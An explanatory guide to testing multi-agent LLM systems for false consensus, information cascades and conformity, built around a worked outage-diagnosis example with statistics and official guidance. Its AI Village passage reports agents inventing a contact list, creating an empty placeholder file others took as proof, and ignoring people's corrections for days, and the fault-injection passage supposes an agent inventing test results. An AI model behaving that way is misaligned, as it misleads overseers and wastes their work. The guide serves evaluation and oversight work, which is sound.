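Suppose a company wants 12 agents to diagnose its software outages, and has records of past outages whose causes its engineers confirmed. The testing team first removes the engineers' conclusions from every file the agents can open. It also sets aside a third of the outages until it has finished changing the design, because a design adjusted to fit one set of cases may do worse on others.

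The team should decide in advance what counts as a right, wrong or undecided run, because these definitions can change the results. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found that between 24 and 57 per cent of the same 100 human groups had reached full consensus on a logic puzzle, depending on the scoring rule. Agents that started from the same answers as the people agreed more often, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons, but their agreement did not track accuracy.

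### Five kinds of run

| Run | Measure | Sign of trouble | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone (independent baseline) | Accuracy of each agent and of a vote on their separate answers | The vote is wrong on the same cases every time | Models, source documents and kinds of evidence |
| Replicate worlds with contact | Right, wrong and undecided worlds for each case | Worlds do worse than the separate vote, or reach different answers to one case | What agents see of one another's verdicts, and when |
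| A wrong option has an early lead | Accuracy compared with worlds where the right option leads | A small lead decides the outcome | Visible counts, and which verdicts go towards the quorum |
| Decisive evidence arrives late | Share of worlds that switch to the right answer, and how long they take | The group keeps its answer | Checks after the quorum, and rules for reopening |
| One member is unreliable | Accuracy compared with worlds where that member is absent | The loss is larger than one vote can explain | Who checks its claims, and what it may change |

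For the baseline, each agent needs the same tools, files and time as it will have in the group. If agents will have different facts in real use, a vote in which they work separately may fail only because the facts are split among them. In that case, the team should also test one agent that has all the facts.

Each replicate world starts with fresh agents and empty shared records. Some variation between worlds is due to chance and would occur even if the agents had no contact. Hashemi and colleagues estimated this chance variation by repeatedly splitting their independent agents into random halves. The outage team can draw random groups of 12 from the answers its agents gave separately and count how often the majority is wrong.

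Asking agents for their private judgements is also worthwhile. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tested nine models that each gave a judgement alone, then made a public decision after seeing ambiguous signals from others. The signals lowered public accuracy by up to 47.8 percentage points, and the agents were wrong about the others' private judgements. A team can ask a copy of each agent, so that the answer does not affect the run.

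To create an early lead, the team adds a few verdicts for a plausible wrong cause to the shared record before the agents start. In matched worlds it adds the same number for the right cause. If accuracy is 90 per cent after a right lead and 40 per cent after a wrong one, the outcome depends mostly on which verdicts came first. The planted verdicts should look like ordinary entries, since models may recognise an obvious conformity experiment. The team can start with one planted verdict and add more to find how large a lead the population can withstand.

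In the late-evidence runs, the team holds back a log file that rules out the leading cause, then gives it to one agent just after the group reaches its quorum. In matched worlds, that agent receives an irrelevant file instead. If the group changes its answer in both cases, it is unstable rather than responsive to evidence. If the group keeps its answer despite the decisive file, the team should check whether the other agents ever received it, because the remedy may be better communication.

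Reid and colleagues describe a case in which agents failed to correct a shared error. In AI Village, a public experiment, models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This is one incident with old models, but few tests would have predicted it. According to Reid and colleagues, current tests of conformity measure how readily agents adopt a wrong answer, not whether they later give it up.

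In the last kind of run, the team replaces one agent with an unreliable one. It might invent test results, pass on damaged files or confidently defend a wrong cause. The team should try it in every role, because a faulty coordinator can do more harm than a faulty voter. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends testing how a compromised agent affects the others.

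### An invented example: four populations with the same score

In this invented example, four populations each diagnose 20 outages in ten replicate worlds per outage, or 200 runs per population. Each population is right in 140 runs, so the overall score does not distinguish them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Undecided runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Outages with the same result in all ten worlds | 20 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
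| Outages that a separate vote gets right | 14 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Right runs if agents cannot see verdicts | 140 | 186 | 143 | 141 |
| Right runs if the group must finish its checks | 140 | 144 | 185 | 138 |

The agents in Population A share an error. They misdiagnose the same six outages in every world, and they also get them wrong in a separate vote. Neither hiding verdicts nor allowing more time helps, so the agents need different evidence or a model that makes different mistakes.

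Population B is prone to cascades. On 17 of the 20 outages, it is right in some worlds and wrong in others, although a separate vote gets nearly all of these outages right. Hiding verdicts removes most of the population's mistakes.

Population C also gives different answers in different worlds, but it stops too soon. It acts when three verdicts agree, and the first three agents to report have often opened only one log file each. Hiding the agents' verdicts from each other changes little because they were not copying each other. Making the group finish its checks before it acts raises the number of correct runs to 185.

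Population D deadlocks in 60 runs, staying split between two causes with similar symptoms until time runs out, but it never acts on a wrong diagnosis. It needs a test that distinguishes the two causes, or a safe default to use at the deadline.

A population can vary little between worlds and still be inaccurate. Population A is wrong on six outages out of 20, though it could look like the most dependable of the four because it gives the same answer to each outage in every world. Its consistency shows only that chance plays little part in the outcome.

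Contact can also produce the same mistake in every world, just as it led all 40 Llama populations in the naming game to the same letter. If a separate vote had been right about population A's six outages, contact would have been the likely cause. The team therefore needs the baseline as well as the replicate worlds. If a real population has several of these faults at once, each change will remove only some of the failures.

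### How many runs are enough

A population that fails in none of 20 independent runs may still have a true failure rate of about 14 per cent. If the rate is *p*, the probability of 20 runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)²⁰

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.139. At 95 per cent confidence, the team can therefore rule out only rates above about 14 per cent. Ruling out rates above 5 per cent takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes 299.

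Comparisons need many runs too. If an early lead for a wrong option lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, the team needs about 60 runs with the early lead and 60 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated runs of one case are not a substitute for more cases. Population A's 60 wrong runs come from only six outages. Treating all 200 runs as independent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 37 per cent for its failure rate. But each outage gave the same result in every world, so the team has observed six failures in 20 cases, and the interval is about 12 to 54 per cent. A team that wants to estimate the failure rate should therefore spend most of its budget on more outages, with a few worlds for each. Many worlds per outage are more useful for finding out why a population fails.

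### Forecasting a cascade from one agent

Running hundreds of worlds takes a lot of computation when the population is large. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026), Baumann and Starnini predicted whole cascades from measurements of one agent. Each agent saw only a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to reshare it.

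The researchers first told Mistral 7B, a small model, how many of the accounts it followed supported a post (for example, 2 of 10) and asked whether it would share the post too. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* sharers among *k* contacts. The response, *f*(*m*, *k*), is the proportion of yes answers.

An agent in the network decides again whenever another of its contacts shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is therefore

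*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

If an agent says yes 10 per cent of the time after one contact shares, 20 per cent after two and 40 per cent after three, the probability that it says yes at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 57 per cent.

The last step applies this to the whole network. Starting from the share of agents that post first, Baumann and Starnini calculated how many sharing contacts the other agents would have, and how many of those agents would then share. They repeated the calculation until the number of agents sharing stopped growing. Agents with many contacts have more weight in the calculation because a cascade reaches them more often.

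The researchers compared these forecasts with simulations in which a language model made every decision for 1,000 agents. The forecasts closely matched the final size of the cascades and the share of first posters needed for a post to reach at least half the network. The researchers acknowledge that a close match is expected when agents respond only to the numbers in the measurement.

The forecast failed when it ignored how many contacts an agent had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, agents shared it between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. In a network with a few highly connected agents, a forecast based on the average response predicted that a large cascade would need 1 per cent or less of agents to post first, but in the full simulations it needed between about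 6 and 15 per cent.

Measuring the agents' response in one large group, where every agent sees every other, did not give a reliable forecast either. The researchers forecast a large cascade from almost any start when they applied that response to the fraction of contacts that had shared, but almost no spread when they applied it to the number of contacts that had shared. A test in a fully connected group therefore cannot show what the same agents will do in a sparse network.

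The topic also matters. Agents shared a post supporting gun ownership 82 per cent of the time when one of their three contacts had shared it, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other three posts. In the sparsest network, it was the only post for which a small increase in the number of first posters set off a sudden large cascade.

The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and two of the posts spread slightly earlier than forecast. The agents had no memory and could not read one another's reasons. With either, their response would depend on more than the number of sharers. The calculation is also less accurate when an agent's contacts are often connected to each other, as colleagues usually are. The method requires many queries, about two million per post to cover every number of contacts up to 155.

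The outage team could still use a small version of this forecast. The team would measure how often one of its 12 agents adopts a wrong diagnosis after seeing between one and eleven others back it. If that rate rose sharply at two or three supporters, the team would know to test early leads of that size in full runs. The forecast cannot replace those runs, because the agents read log files and arguments as well as counts.

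### What to log, and when to reopen a decision

Once the population is in use, the right answers are no longer known in advance, so the team has to judge a decision partly by how the agents reached it. The log should record three things for every verdict:

- which files the agent opened and which tests it ran, with the results
- which other verdicts and messages it had seen by then
- when it gave the verdict, and when it changed it.

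Suppose nine of the 12 agents blame the database for an outage. The log might show that two of them tested the database and the other seven read those two verdicts before giving their own. The nine votes then rest on at most two separate checks, so they should not count as nine independent votes.

The timing of support is a weaker clue. If seven agents change their minds within a minute of one message, they may be copying, or the message may contain a decisive test result. Reviewers can distinguish these explanations if the log records whether any of the seven repeated the test.

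Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identity, since several may share a model and a name. They also suggest logging both a message and what an agent inferred from it, and labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence used. Such a label might have exposed the empty contact list in AI Village. An agent's written reasoning is useful, but it does not always match how the agent reached its answer, so the record of files and tests is better evidence. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure.

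The team should decide in advance which signs reopen a decision. Good candidates are:

- a test or document behind the decision turns out to be wrong, or nobody can trace its origin
- the log shows fewer separate checks than the quorum required
- agents' private judgements no longer support the public decision
- an agent that others relied on proves faulty
- someone reports an option or result that the group never considered
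- the repair does not end the outage.

Disagreement alone should not reopen a decision, or a dissatisfied agent could keep the group from ever acting. When a decision is reopened, agents that have not seen the old verdict should examine the evidence first. Otherwise the option that won before starts the new discussion with an early lead. Reopening a decision helps little after an action that nobody can undo, so the team should check the log before the group takes any such action.

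### What official guidance asks for

The Australian report came out in August 2026. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It suggests safeguards and leaves each organisation to decide which ones its risks justify.

The report's advice on false consensus includes hiding other agents' answers during the first response, varying the order in which agents contribute, and mixing models and prompts. The experiments on separate verdicts support hiding answers well. The evidence for mixing models is weaker, and the report notes that AI Village already had a mixture of models. The report also suggests a devil's advocate and prompts that tell agents to reflect. Reflection prompts need caution, because the one Hussain and Nielbo tested also made models reject valid corrections.

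Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows. They suggest introducing faults, such as missing agents, delayed replies and contradictory results, and observing whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers. They also recommend testing the human reviewers by putting known mistakes into the work under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. They acknowledge that simplified tests may be a poor guide to real use, and call for new standards for evaluating groups of agents.

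In the framework it updated in May 2026, Singapore's IMDA asks organisations to test agents both individually and together, in realistic settings and on varied data. Organisations should repeat the tests, sometimes with slight changes to the input, and then introduce the agents gradually. A new model, a changed tool or unusual behaviour should prompt a review, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. Such reviews matter for groups because a new model can change how readily agents follow one another, even if it is more accurate alone. In its advice on testing, IMDA does not specify how many repetitions are enough, so an organisation could follow the advice, run a test 20 times and see no failures in a system that fails 14 per cent of the time.

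Other guidance is mainly about security. In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the six, advises organisations to introduce agents in stages, limit them to low-risk tasks, restrict their access and monitor them continuously. In July it also called for alerts about unusual behaviour and a way to stop agents during a task. These measures limit the damage from a bad decision, but they do not show whether the agents reached it independently.

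Technical standards are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST began a programme for AI agents in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's stated concerns are security, identity and whether different systems can work together.
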